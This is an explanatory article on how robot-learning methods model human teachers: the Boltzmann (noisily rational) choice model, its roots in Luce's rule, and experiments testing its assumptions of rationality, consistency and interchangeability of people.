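# The "spherical human" assumption in robot learning

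## What do robot-learning methods assume about people?

Robots can learn a task from people instead of following hand-written code. A person guides the robot's arm through a motion, pushes the arm back when it strays, or picks the better of two attempts, and a learning algorithm turns this input into behaviour. The algorithm needs a model of how people produce the input, and the usual models are simple. They describe someone who nearly always acts on what they want, behaves the same way from day to day, and is interchangeable with everyone else in the dataset. In 2024, the roboticist Matthew Gombolay named this simplified person the "spherical human" in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* and urged researchers to stop assuming one.

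The name comes from a joke about physicists, as Gombolay explains in a footnote. A dairy farmer asks the local university why his milk yields are low, and a physicist returns with a solution that works only for spherical cows in a vacuum. Gombolay argues that robot learning has stayed in the laboratory after decades of research partly because "researchers typically assume humans are 'oracles'" without cognitive biases. Dylan Losey, who runs a robotics group at Virginia Tech, makes a milder version of this point in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (2025), writing that most research looks for better imitation algorithms when the human matters just as much.

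Gombolay never defines the spherical human formally. His paper is a six-page overview, largely of his own group's methods, and the phrase works there as a slogan. But the particular complaints in it fall into three groups. Even experts, he writes, use suboptimal strategies. Seasonal factory workers keep changing over the months of their employment, and their performance never levels off. And pilots fly the same task so differently that, on his reading of a 1992 study, a separate policy for each pilot is more practical than one policy for all. These complaints correspond to three idealisations: that people are nearly rational, that they are consistent over time, and that they are interchangeable. The three-way division is not Gombolay's own. It sorts his points by the place where each idealisation enters the mathematics. (One further complaint, that people do not understand how robots perceive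 and decide, cuts across the division, because a confused teacher may be clumsy, may change as the confusion lifts, and will differ from an engineer.)

### A decision problem with the reward missing

Gombolay states the learning problem as a Markov decision process without a reward function. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of acting step by step under uncertainty. The remaining parts are a set of states, or situations; a set of actions; the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state; a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones; and a distribution over starting states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer adds a reward function, which gives outcomes or actions a numerical score, and the robot searches for the policy that collects the most reward. A policy is a rule that gives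 the robot's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In Gombolay's version, the reward function exists only in the person's head, and the robot has to work from what the person does.

Suppose a household robot carries coffee to a desk with a laptop on it. The short path passes over the laptop and the long one goes around it. A reward function might take three features of a path (its length, the time the cup spends above the laptop, and the tilt of the cup), multiply each by a weight, and add the results. The weights are the parameters θ, and R(ξ; θ) is the score of a whole path, or trajectory, ξ. For someone who worries about the laptop, the weight on time spent above it is large and negative.

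People can supply evidence about θ in several ways. In a demonstration, the person performs the task through the robot, either by moving its arm by hand (kinesthetic teaching) or by remote control (teleoperation). In a correction, the person watches the robot and intervenes when it errs, for instance by pushing the arm away from the laptop. In a preference comparison, the person sees two robot behaviours and says which is better. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, 2025) adds evaluation, in which the person scores a single behaviour, and describes the limitations of each kind of evidence. A demonstrator has to be able to do the task. Rankings don't require this, but they give no absolute measure of performance, and the robot learns little from them when all the options are similar.

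Two families of methods use this evidence. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions, so if the person moved the arm left in one state, the policy moves it left in similar states. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward function that best explains what the person did, and the robot then uses that reward to plan its own actions. Learning the reward helps when circumstances change. If someone moves the laptop, a robot that has learned the weight on "time above the laptop" can work out a new path, while a cloned policy has learned only the old movements. But behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward, so inverse reinforcement learning also needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on reward. In most of the literature, that assumption is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model.

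### From Luce's choice rule to the Boltzmann model

The model began in mathematical psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choices from menus, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, restate. Take a menu M and a smaller menu M′ inside it. The probability of choosing option a from M equals the probability of choosing a from M′ alone, multiplied by the probability that a choice from M falls somewhere in M′:

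P(a, M) = P(a, M′) × P(M′, M)

Now let M′ contain just two options, a and b. Write the axiom once for a and once for b, divide one line by the other, and the common factor P(M′, M) cancels. What remains is that the odds of a against b are the same whatever else is on the menu. So choose any option as a yardstick and let v(a) be the odds of a against it. Probabilities on a menu must add up to one, which gives Luce's choice rule, as long as every option has some chance:

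P(a, M) = v(a) / Σ v(b), with the sum over all options b in M

Since v is always positive, it has a logarithm. Call it u(a), and the rule becomes P(a, M) = exp(u(a)) / Σ exp(u(b)). This step costs nothing: Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that the two forms fit exactly the same data. The commitment comes next, when roboticists put the person's reward in the exponent, multiplied by a number β:

P(a | θ, β) = exp(β · R(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · R(b; θ))

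This is the Boltzmann model, and β is the rationality coefficient, which says how reliably the modelled person picks the better option.

Suppose the coffee robot's path around the laptop has reward 1 and the path over it has reward 0. The person then chooses the path around it with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1). At β = 0 this is 0.50, so the person chooses at random. At β = 1 it is 0.73, so the person takes the worse path more than one time in four. At β = 5 it is 0.993, so the person takes the worse path about once in 150 choices.

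A robot uses the same formula in reverse to infer preferences from choices. Suppose the person prefers either the path round the laptop or the path over it by one point, and the robot starts by giving each possibility a probability of 50%. After the person chooses the path round the laptop once, Bayes' rule puts the probability that they prefer it at 50% if β = 0, 73% if β = 1 and 99.3% if β = 5. So β also sets how much weight the robot gives each observation. If an engineer sets it too high, the robot draws firm conclusions from a single hand movement.

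β appears in the formula only multiplied by the reward, so a careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one can make identical choices. A value of β, or a comparison of β between people, is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the reward is fixed.

One explanation for why errors take this exponential form goes back to a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this model, each option makes a fluctuating impression, its true value plus a random disturbance, and people pick whichever impression is strongest at that moment. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, recounts a proof by Holman and Marley that the model gives Luce's rule if the disturbances are independent and follow the double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell curve. He then proves that no other distribution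 gives Luce's rule once the experiment includes choices among three options.

*Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) bases another justification for the Boltzmann model on Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. It assumes only that the person falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε on average. Assuming nothing else means choosing the probability distribution with the greatest entropy (the most spread-out one) that meets this condition. That distribution is the Boltzmann model, with a β that falls as ε rises. In the coffee example, an average loss of 0.27 points corresponds to β = 1 and a loss of 0.007 to β = 5. A negative β would describe somebody who prefers the worse option.

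Neither argument fixes a weakness that the model inherits from the axiom. If the odds between two options never depend on what else is available, near-copies of an option count as new options. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 80 online participants, who each chose a path across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw a grid with two extra paths on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that only 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. The prediction was too low because the model counts similar paths as separate options, not because the participants were irrational. An alternative model that groups similar paths together predicted 47.5%, which the data did not rule out. The second group had only 37 people, and they were choosing lines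 on a screen. Still, the problem is worse for a real robot arm, because its possible movements form a continuum in which every path has countless near-copies.

### Where the three idealisations enter

A dataset contains many choices, often by many people. Number the people i and the occasions t. On occasion t, person i picks option cᵢₜ from a set of options Cᵢₜ. In full generality the person has reward parameters θᵢₜ and a rationality coefficient βᵢₜ for that occasion, and the probability of the whole dataset, its likelihood, is a product over everybody and every occasion:

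L = Πᵢ Πₜ [ exp(βᵢₜ · R(cᵢₜ; θᵢₜ)) / Σ exp(βᵢₜ · R(c; θᵢₜ)) ], with the sum over all c in Cᵢₜ

The exponent builds in near-rationality. For any β above zero, the best option is the most likely one, and serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones. Defining the set Cᵢₜ also depends on the assumption that the engineer knows which options the person was weighing. A novice with a joystick may be unable to produce the smooth path that the model counts among the alternatives, and the robot will then mistake a lack of skill for a preference. The formula also assumes that the person chooses only for the sake of the task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes the "expert demonstrator" of classical inverse reinforcement learning as someone who pursues the objective without considering what the robot will conclude from their behavior.

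When the engineer drops the subscript t and writes θᵢ and βᵢ, they assume that each person is consistent, wanting the same thing with the same reliability in the fiftieth demonstration as in the first. The model can then treat the effects of practice, fatigue and changes of mind only as noise. Part of this idealisation is present even with the subscript, because multiplying the terms together treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones, given θ and β.

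Dropping the subscript i as well leaves one θ and one β for everyone, which is the assumption of homogeneity. Pooling means training one model on several people's data as if one person had produced it. It hides differences in what people want (θᵢ), in their skill (for which βᵢ is a rough stand-in), and in their strategy. Two people may want the same thing and be equally good at getting it, yet one always passes the laptop on the left and the other on the right. The formula has no parameter for that habit, so the model can only represent it as random variation or, wrongly, as a difference in what the two people want.

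Engineers have a good reason to make these cuts. Suppose ten people give 50 demonstrations each, and the reward has three weights. With every subscript, there are 2,000 unknowns (three weights and a β for each of 500 demonstrations) and only 500 observations, which is too few to estimate them. Dropping t leaves 40 unknowns (four per person), and dropping i as well leaves four.

Some methods simplify people less. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a likelihood in which each piece of feedback has its own β but all feedback shares one reward. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches a model in which each person acts from habit with some probability and otherwise follows the Boltzmann rule with their own β. This relaxes the assumption of near-rationality, though the habits do not change over time.

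### Behaviour cloning assumes much the same

Behaviour cloning also idealises people, although it contains no reward and no β. In its usual probabilistic form, it searches for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable, by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of a state s and an action a. Baraka and colleagues define a demonstration as a set of such pairs "sampled from the execution of the expert's policy". This definition contains all three idealisations, since it implies a single policy that does not vary between people or over time, and an expert whose policy is worth copying.

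Unlike the Boltzmann model, behaviour cloning assumes near-rationality only when the robot acts on what it has learned. The cloned policy can describe a person's behaviour without assuming that they are maximising anything, and given enough data it will reproduce a bias as faithfully as a skill. If a person fumbles a grasp in one demonstration out of ten, the best-fitting policy fumbles with probability 0.1. A robot that had learned a reward with a finite β could treat the fumble as a slip and plan without it. In this respect, behaviour cloning depends more on the person performing the task well than the Boltzmann model does.

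### Why the model is popular, and what it leaves out

Bobu and colleagues wanted to replace the Boltzmann model, but they credit it with "great successes" in mobile robots, autonomous cars and robot arms, for inferring what people want and predicting what they will do next. Economists call the same formula the logit model, and neuroscientists call it softmax. Without subscripts, it adds one number, β, to the reward's parameters, and engineers often set that number by hand.

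The exponential formula also covers many kinds of evidence. Jeon and colleagues interpret nine kinds of feedback from earlier research as choices by a nearly rational person, although they had to alter some of the original methods slightly to fit. For each kind, the engineer specifies the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for, and the formula then gives the probability that the person chooses each option.

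| Kind of feedback | Options in the model | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | The two behaviours on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | The robot stopping where it is, or finishing its path |

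A robot can therefore multiply the evidence from a morning's demonstrations by the evidence from an afternoon's corrections. Whether inference with the model is tractable depends on the type of feedback, though researchers often describe it as tractable without saying so. The sum in the denominator has two terms for a preference comparison, but for a demonstration it runs over every possible trajectory. Jeon and colleagues say that exact inference is often intractable. In practice, researchers approximate the sum or use only the most likely θ.

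The standard model has allowed for random error since Luce, so critics overstate their case when they say it assumes perfect people. Taken literally, the charge that roboticists treat people as oracles describes the limit in which β goes to infinity. Each choice then becomes a hard constraint, requiring the chosen option to have at least as much reward as every alternative. If the coffee drinker goes round the laptop twice and over it once, no reward function that prefers either path can satisfy all the constraints. Some early inverse reinforcement learning did start from constraints of this kind, but it penalised violations instead of forbidding them. A finite β avoids the contradiction. At β = 1, the same three choices leave the robot 73% confident that the person prefers the path round.

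The Boltzmann model cannot represent systematic error. If someone consistently picks a worse option more often than a better one, no positive β will fit, and the learner will conclude that the person prefers the worse option. Milli, who derives the model from satisficing, devotes the last third of her thesis to people who break the assumption, including those who choose in order to teach and those who give in to temptation. Gombolay describes the data people provide as "stochastic, inconsistent, and misleading". The Boltzmann model handles stochastic data well, but inconsistent data require the time subscript that most methods drop, and misleading data require something other than the person's reward in the exponent.

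## Do people choose rationally when they work with a robot?

The Boltzmann model allows for random errors, such as a thumb slipping on the joystick, but not for systematic ones, such as reliably preferring the worse of two options. Collecting more data doesn't remove a systematic error, because it never averages out. To find one, an experimenter needs a choice in which one option is clearly better but most people take the other.

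It is hard to know which option is better, because the reward exists only in the person's head. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) attached money or points to the outcomes and found that most people chose the option with the lower average payoff. This is the clearest published challenge to the Boltzmann model from people working with a robot, but it is weaker than it first appears. Some other apparent failures of reason have different causes.

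### A yellow light and two towers

The first experiment was an online survey of 30 people. Each imagined returning a rental car and reaching a traffic light that had just turned yellow. Accelerating risked a $500 ticket for running a red light, while stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. In some questions the light turned red 95% of the time, and in others 5%. Kwon and colleagues also varied what people knew about these odds, and whether they had eight seconds to decide or as long as they liked. In every situation, most people stopped, which costs less on average than accelerating when the chance of a red light is 95%, but more when it is 5%.

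Carelessness doesn't explain this, because people chose the better option in 93% of trials when the average payoffs of the two options were far apart. Ignorance of the odds explains some of it. In one version of the question, people were told only that the light would turn red "with some probability", and a driver who doesn't know that the probability is 5% makes no mistake by stopping. But most people also stopped when they were told the exact figure, or that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated.

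In the second experiment, a person and a real robot arm stacked cups into a tower. They could build a stable tower, which was worth 20 points and never fell, or an unstable one, which took less effort and was worth 105 points but fell about 80% of the time and then scored nothing. Ten people from Stanford University each practised ten times and then built two towers that counted. Kwon and colleagues encouraged them to score as many points as possible. They built the stable tower in 15 of the 20 final trials (75%). The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the project gives a higher figure, 84%, for preliminary studies.

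The unstable tower pays 105 points one time in five, or 21 points on average. With expected points as the reward, the Boltzmann model gives the stable tower this probability:

P(stable) = exp(20β) / (exp(20β) + exp(21β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β))

This value is 0.50 at β = 0, 0.27 at β = 1, and 0.007 at β = 5. No positive β raises it above 0.50, so the model comes closest to the participants at β = 0, where choices are random. A negative β would match the 75%, but it would also imply that people prefer a certain 20 points to a certain 105.

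### What cumulative prospect theory changes

Kwon and colleagues kept the exponential formula and changed what goes into the exponent. In place of expected points they used a value from cumulative prospect theory, a description of how people choose under risk that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. The theory first bends the rewards. A gain or loss of size x has the value

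v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(−x) = −λ · x^α for a loss

If α is below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before, so the difference between 100 and 110 points feels smaller than the difference between 0 and 10. If λ is above 1, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. (The full version allows a separate exponent for losses.)

The theory then replaces each probability p with a decision weight:

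w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ below 1, rare events get more weight than their probability, and common events get less. When a choice has several possible outcomes, the theory ranks them and applies w to the running total of their probabilities, which is why it is called "cumulative."

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated: α = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, a 5% chance of a ticket is weighted as about 11%. A driver who minimises average cost stops at the yellow light only if the late fine is below $25, which is 5% of $500. A driver who follows prospect theory stops for any fine up to about $41. For fines between those two amounts, prospect theory predicts the cautious majority but the Boltzmann model does not. Loss aversion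 doesn't affect this choice because the ticket and the fine are both losses, so λ cancels. In the model that Kwon and colleagues fitted to the survey, drivers similarly overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. In the 95% condition, where most people chose well, both models fitted equally well.

The better prediction also helped the robot work with people in the lab. With the Boltzmann model, the arm reached for a cup that suited the unstable tower, often got in the person's way, and had to plan a new movement. When it used prospect theory, the robot predicted that the person would build the stable tower and took a cup that helped. The pairs finished sooner, the arm travelled a shorter distance, and participants rated the work as more efficient. These gains are tentative because the study had only ten participants, and the result for distance (t = 2.24) falls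 just short of the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

A simpler robot might have done as well. If the arm had counted which tower people built during practice and expected them to build it again, it would presumably have predicted the stable tower without any theory of risk. So the lab study supports the claim that robots work better with people when they correctly predict their choices, but it can't show that prospect theory is the right way to predict those choices.

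### Was the stable tower a mistake?

The case that people chose badly depends on a difference of one percentage point in how often the unstable tower fell. If it fell 81% of the time instead of 80%, the two towers would earn the same reward on average, and at any higher rate the stable tower would be the better choice. The participants in the lab had to learn the rate from experience. Even if someone had built the unstable tower in all ten practice trials, there was a 38% chance that it would stand at most once, and the stable tower would then have looked like the better choice. Telling a fall rate of 80% from one of 81% with the usual statistical confidence would take more than 6,000 towers.

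Even someone who knew the exact rate could reasonably take the certain points. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, allows each additional point to be worth a little less than the last, so it doesn't require people to maximise their average points. Even if the value of x points is x^0.97, which is almost a straight line, the stable tower is the better choice. Participants also had only two towers that counted, so anyone who built the unstable tower both times had a 64% chance of scoring nothing, while building the stable one twice guaranteed 40 points. Participants were told to score as many points as possible, but not how to weigh those prospects.

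If an engineer puts a slightly curved reward into the Boltzmann formula, the stable tower becomes the best option and the formula gives it a probability above one half. The model's mistake was therefore to assume that the points on the scoreboard are the person's reward, and the engineer can keep the exponential rule.

Prospect theory doesn't explain people's choice of tower on its own either. With Tversky and Kahneman's values, the certain 20 points are worth 14.0 and the unstable tower is worth 15.7, because the theory treats a 20% chance of success as if it were 26%. It therefore predicts that people will gamble on the unstable tower. It predicts that they will choose the stable one if α is below about 0.81, or if they think of the 20 points as already theirs and see a collapse as losing them. Both explanations are plausible, but the tower choices alone can't show which is right. A model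 with several adjustable parameters can easily fit a single proportion, such as 75%. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their model could overfit if the robot has too little data.

Kwon and colleagues' best evidence of a systematic error is a smaller experiment in the appendix. Seventeen people played two maze games, each with a two-minute limit. Each game had two mazes with the same walls but different rewards. Players could see the rewards in both mazes but knew only that they had a 95% chance of being in the first and a 5% chance of being in the second. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to each player's choices in one game and tested them on the other, to guard against overfitting. Prospect theory predicted the new choices better on average. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 players pursued a 5% chance of 25 points, worth 1.25 on average, instead of a certain 2 points. But 15 of the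 17 avoided a road that offered 1.6 points with a 5% risk of losing 10, and took one worth about 0.9, although the risky road was worth more on average.

The players sought risk in the first case and avoided it in the second, so a reward that curves in one direction can explain only one of these choices. Giving too much weight to a 5% chance explains both. The first majority is weak evidence, however, because at least 12 of the 17 players would have gambled about 7% of the time if they had been tossing coins. The mazes were also hard to work out in two minutes, so some players may have made rough guesses instead of weighing the odds.

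### Newer tests, and one with real people

Later work has more often adopted prospect theory than tested it. Smith and Zhang (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, built an agent that infers how its partner responds to risk and adapts. With simulated partners, it coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner. Tung and colleagues simulated people comparing robot movements near pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. A learner that assumed prospect theory did better when the simulated people followed it, but a simpler learner did better when they maximised expected utility, because prospect theory's extra parameters only made learning less efficient. These results show that a robot benefits from the right model of people, but they don't establish which model fits real people.

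*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did test real people, though only ten. Each participant held the handle of a robot that would either carry it 25 cm forward to a target or pull it to the left. A screen showed the probability of the leftward pull, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Participants could relax and let the robot help, or brace in advance by pressing to the right. Bracing took effort because the pull was 80% of the force that each person could manageably hold for three seconds.

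Five people braced almost regardless of the odds. The other five braced more often as the pull became more likely. When the probability was 10%, they typically braced in fewer than 10% of trials, and at high probabilities more than half of them braced more often than the pull came. Lin and colleagues interpret this as underestimating the low probability and overestimating the high ones, and call it broadly consistent with prospect theory. But in the usual form of prospect theory, people do the opposite and give too much weight to rare events.

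Nor is this behaviour clearly an error. Following the scoring that Lin and colleagues use, let success be worth 1, failure −1, and the effort of bracing cost C. If the pull comes with probability p, relaxing is worth 1 − 2p on average and bracing is worth 1 − C. Bracing is therefore better by 2p − C, and a rational person braces whenever p is above C/2 and never otherwise. Matching the odds, by bracing in 10% of trials when the pull comes 10% of the time, would be the mistake. A nearly rational person braces less than that at low probabilities and more at high ones, as these five people tended to do. The Boltzmann model gives the exact shape:

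P(brace) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − C)))

As a function of p, a Boltzmann model with undistorted probabilities gives the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, a standard statistical method that Lin and colleagues used for comparison. They found that logistic regression described the choices about as well as prospect theory did, so the Boltzmann model also works about as well for the people who weighed the odds. They write that their findings don't establish prospect theory as the best model, and that its fitted parameters shifted with the starting values of the computation.

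The five who always braced may have been rational too. For anyone whose cost C is below 0.2, bracing is the right choice even at 10%. One participant explained afterwards that "the extra effort is not a concern". Another said that they trusted themselves more than the robot, which suggests they doubted the probability on the screen. Always bracing can be rational for someone who has a different reward because they care little about effort, or a different belief because they distrust the display.

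### When the model miscounts the options

The grid experiment by Bobu and colleagues shows that a model can mispredict people's choices even when they make no mistakes. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group, which saw two extra paths on the right, would go left, but 41% did.

The 23% follows from the choices of the first group, which saw one good path on each side. If 47.5% of people go left and 52.5% go right, the left path has 0.905 times the weight of the right one. The Boltzmann model keeps this ratio and gives each of the three right-hand paths the same weight:

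P(left) = 0.905 / (0.905 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.23

The alternative model from Bobu and colleagues, called LESS, divides the weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are. The three paths on the right then count for a third each:

P(left) = 0.905 / (0.905 + ⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = 0.475

All four paths had the same length, so none of them was a mistake. A person who first decides to go left or right, and then picks a path, has no reason to go right more often when the right side has more paths.

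The experiment supports this account less firmly than its published test suggests. That test treats the 23% as an exact prediction, but the figure depends on a first group of only 40 people, 19 of whom went left. In the second group, 15 of 37 did. Allowing for chance in both groups, the gap between the Boltzmann prediction and the data is about 1.8 standard errors, a little below the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. LESS fits better, but both models predicted that the three right-hand paths would be equally popular, and participants favoured one of them.

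The argument about counting is stronger than the evidence from this one experiment, because on a real arm the count depends partly on the programmer. The arm can move in infinitely many ways, so programmers sum over a random sample of movements. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm by hand through household tasks, including carrying coffee without passing over a laptop. They then ran the inference repeatedly with different samples. In the laptop task, with 100 sampled movements or fewer, the Boltzmann model's conclusions from one person's demonstration varied more between samples than those of LESS. With 300 or more, the difference disappeared. When they combined the demonstrations of all 12 people, the simpler Boltzmann model gave the more consistent results. The experiment couldn't test which model was more accurate, because with real people there was no true reward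 to check against.

### When people are wrong about the machine

Suppose someone steering the coffee robot expects the arm to stop as soon as they release the joystick, but it coasts for a moment. They release the joystick too late, and the cup ends up above the laptop. They chose well given where they expected the cup to go, even though the result was bad. The error is systematic because they will make it every time until they learn how the arm moves, and it isn't caused by their attitude to risk.

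*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models people of this kind. It assumes that a user, simulated or real, picks an action with probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is roughly the total reward the user expects to follow from it. Q depends on how the user thinks the machine moves, rather than on how it really moves, as in the standard version. An algorithm then searches for the beliefs that best explain the user's actions. It needs tasks with a known reward, and preferably several of them, because with a single goal it could explain any action by supposing that the user expects every action to lead there.

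Twelve people tested the method by playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and seemed to play as if gravity were weaker than it was. The physics settings that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real game. Reddy and colleagues then added an assistant that used these settings to work out where the player expected each action to lead. It then fired whichever thrusters would take the craft there. With this help, people landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

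The improvement shows that the fitted settings were useful, but not that the players believed the game worked that way. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts late will also play as if it were slower. The assistant cut the average speed of the craft by 30%, which would help a slow player whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues raise a related possibility, that people may know how a machine moves but plan with a simplified version because planning with the real one is too demanding. Their method also assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which suits an experienced user better than a beginner. They used only simulated users to test how false beliefs affect a learned reward.

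### When people cannot do what they intend

A person may also know what they want, understand the robot, and still be unable to make it do the task. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to show an assistive arm how to carry coffee. The arm has many joints to coordinate, and the person's best attempt spills most of the cup. The problem is that, in the usual methods, the denominator of the Boltzmann formula includes every movement the robot can physically make.

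Even in a toy case, a robot that misjudges which options a person has can infer the opposite of what they want. Suppose a person who wants to keep coffee in a cup spills 75% of it, the least they can manage. The robot considers only two possibilities, that the person wants to spill as little as possible or as much as possible. With β at 5 and the reward running from 0 to 1, the robot will be 92% confident that the person wanted to spill if it thinks they could have spilled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If it correctly assumes that they could only have spilled 75% or 100%, it will be 78% confident that they wanted to keep the coffee in the cup.

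A robot rarely knows what a person can do, and watching them is a slow way to find out, because people trying to teach a task avoid showing their worst attempts. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or flip it over, there is at most a 29% chance that they will flip it even once in 50 demonstrations. Their method therefore generates alternatives from each demonstration by adding small errors, using fewer joystick commands, or making fewer changes between commands, assuming that anyone who produced the original could also have produced these. The robot learns little if this list of alternatives is too short, and can become certain of the wrong goal if it is too long.

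Ten students then taught a robot arm three tasks with a joystick. In one task the joystick couldn't rotate the arm, in another random noise disturbed its motion, and in the coffee task moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. From three to five demonstrations per task, the new method estimated the intended reward more accurately than a standard method that assumes people can demonstrate anything. But Jonnavittula and Losey built these limits into the tasks, so their study doesn't show how often such limits matter outside the laboratory. Their method also assumes that the person is trying hard. Somebody who could hold the cup level but doesn't mind a spill might give the same demonstration, and the robot would wrongly infer that they care about keeping the coffee in the cup.

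## Does one person teach the same way every time?

The same person teaches differently from one attempt to the next, even when nothing about them has changed. People also improve with practice, get worse as they tire, and react to the robot, for instance by losing confidence when it fails. Someone who spills the coffee today may carry it level next week, but a model that doesn't let the teacher change over time can treat the difference only as noise.

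The standard Boltzmann model accounts only for random scatter in a person's choices. If people improve with practice, a single β is too high for their first attempts and too low for their later ones. If they react to the robot, their choices depend on one another, but the model treats them as independent.

### Reversed and circular choices

The simplest way to test how much a person's answers vary is to ask the same question twice. In 1989 the economist Colin Camerer, and separately Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, asked participants to repeat choices between gambles and found that participants changed their answers roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

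Such reversals are consistent with the Boltzmann model. If a person picks the better option with probability p each time, two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A reversal rate of 25% corresponds to p = 0.85, which the model gives when β times the difference in reward is about 1.76.

Circular choices are more serious, because no reward function can rank three paths if someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. But scatter alone produces some circles. A person who tosses a coin for each of the three comparisons will produce one a quarter of the time. Experimenters therefore repeat each comparison and look at the majority. Under the Boltzmann model, if a is usually chosen over b and b is usually chosen over c, then a must usually be chosen over c, whatever the values of θ and β.

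Amos Tversky reported violations of this rule in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). His five gambles ran from 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00 to 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. He expected people to overlook the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and last gambles and take the better odds. From 18 students, he selected eight who had shown signs of this pattern, gave them each comparison 20 times, and reported that most of them made circular choices.

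Later researchers disputed how common this is. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a corrected statistical test and found a clear violation in only one of the eight students. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argued that a person's majority choices can form a circle even when their preferences don't. Someone whose ranking is a, b, c a third of the time, b, c, a another third, and c, a, b the rest will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a two-thirds of the time each, although each ranking is coherent. In a new version of Tversky's experiment, nearly all the participants' choices fitted a mixture of coherent rankings. Michael Birnbaum objected that this analysis treats repeated answers as independent, which can hide circular preferences, but his own experiments also found few people who chose in circles consistently.

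So intransitivity is probably a minor problem for robots that learn from comparisons, at least if people judge movements as they judge gambles. Fluctuating preferences could matter more. A learner could represent the person with three rankings by letting θ change between occasions, but no fixed reward would reproduce that person's choices.

### Five sessions with a robot that wasn't learning

In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo measured the effect of practice. They invited 28 students, none of whom had taught a robot before, to five sessions each with Pepper, a humanoid robot. In every session, the students guided Pepper's left arm by hand through four cleaning tasks. Two were clearing objects such as paper clips from part of a table, and two were wiping marker off a whiteboard. Nobody told the students how to move the arm, and the experimenter watched from the next room.

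The main measure of success was the share of the area that a student cleaned, which a coder estimated from photographs viewed in random order. The average rose from 78.5% in the first session to 89.7% in the third and 91.2% in the fifth. Students also reported less effort and taught faster, so the improvement didn't come from longer demonstrations.

The averages conceal three patterns. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group students by their success in the table tasks, where results were generally lower:

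| Group | Students | Success in the table tasks |
|---|---|---|
| High-achieving | 9 | Averaged at least 80% in every session |
| Improving | 15 | Started lower, then reached at least 87.5% in a later session |
| Low-achieving | 4 | Reached 67.5% at best, with no noticeable improvement |

Video recordings suggest that the improving students got better by using both hands and by moving the robot's upper arm, which lets a teacher reach more of the table. With each session, the share of teaching time they spent using both hands rose by nearly five percentage points, and the share they spent holding the upper arm rose by nearly seven. The low-achieving students barely touched the upper arm and used both hands about a third as much as the others.

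These students may have gained new options as well as a higher β, so a robot that ignored the change could mistake their early lack of skill for a preference.

Pepper recorded the movements but had no learning algorithm. At the end of each session it played one of three prepared motions (no cleaning, partial cleaning or full cleaning), which the experimenter chose to match the student's best attempt at the table. The study therefore can't show whether a robot would have learned more from the later demonstrations. It also can't separate the effect of practice from that of this rough feedback. Comparisons between the groups need some caution too, because the researchers defined the groups by the same scores they then compared, and a student who had an unlucky first session could land in the improving group. The rise in the overall average doesn't depend on the grouping.

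A two-session experiment by Sakr and colleagues found a similar split. Of 27 people, 12 gave high-quality demonstrations from the start, and the other 15 did so only in the second session. No low-achieving group appeared, perhaps because some participants had experience with robots. In both experiments, more than half of the teachers were still improving after their first session, but many robot-learning studies collect all their data during a teacher's first session.

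People's performance also commonly declines as an extended task goes on, as *LOPAL* (Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee, 2026) notes. A dataset collected in one long sitting may therefore contain both improvement and decline, and averaging it will hide both.

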